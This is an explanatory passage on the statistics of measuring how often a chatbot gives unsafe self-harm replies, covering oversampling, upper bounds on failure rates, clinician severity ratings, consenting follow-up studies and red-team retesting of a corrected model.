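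The developer could estimate the real rate with less testing by replaying real conversations and oversampling the risky ones. A filter that flags 0.05% of messages would find 2,000 in a collection of four million. If the new model failed on 4% of those, they would add two failures per 100,000 messages to the overall rate. The developer would also have to sample the unflagged messages. If 100,000 of these produced no failures, the true rate among unflagged messages could still be as high as three in 100,000, which is more than the flagged messages add. A broader filter would leave fewer failures among the unflagged messages but cause more false alarms.

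Even an accurate rate would not measure harm. The clinicians reading the 12 replies could also judge how dangerous each would be to a person at risk, which would add little work and give a rough idea of severity. To learn what happens to people, the developer would need to follow users who have agreed to it. Giving people in crisis a model with a known fault for the sake of a trial would be wrong. But if the developer releases a corrected version gradually, it could compare consenting users who already have it with those still waiting, and ask whether they sought help afterwards. The test should also include long conversations, since OpenAI has found that danger can emerge gradually.

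The confirmed failures would already disprove any claim that the model never gives unsafe replies about self-harm. Repeating the same 400 prompts after a fix would prove little, because the developer may have trained the model on them. If the model passed 400 new, independent prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind would be at most about 0.75%. For the claim to cover people who keep trying, skilled testers would first need to show that they can reliably break the uncorrected model, then spend hours on each attempt to break the corrected one. If ten independent attempts all failed, the chance that the next would succeed could still be as high as 26%.
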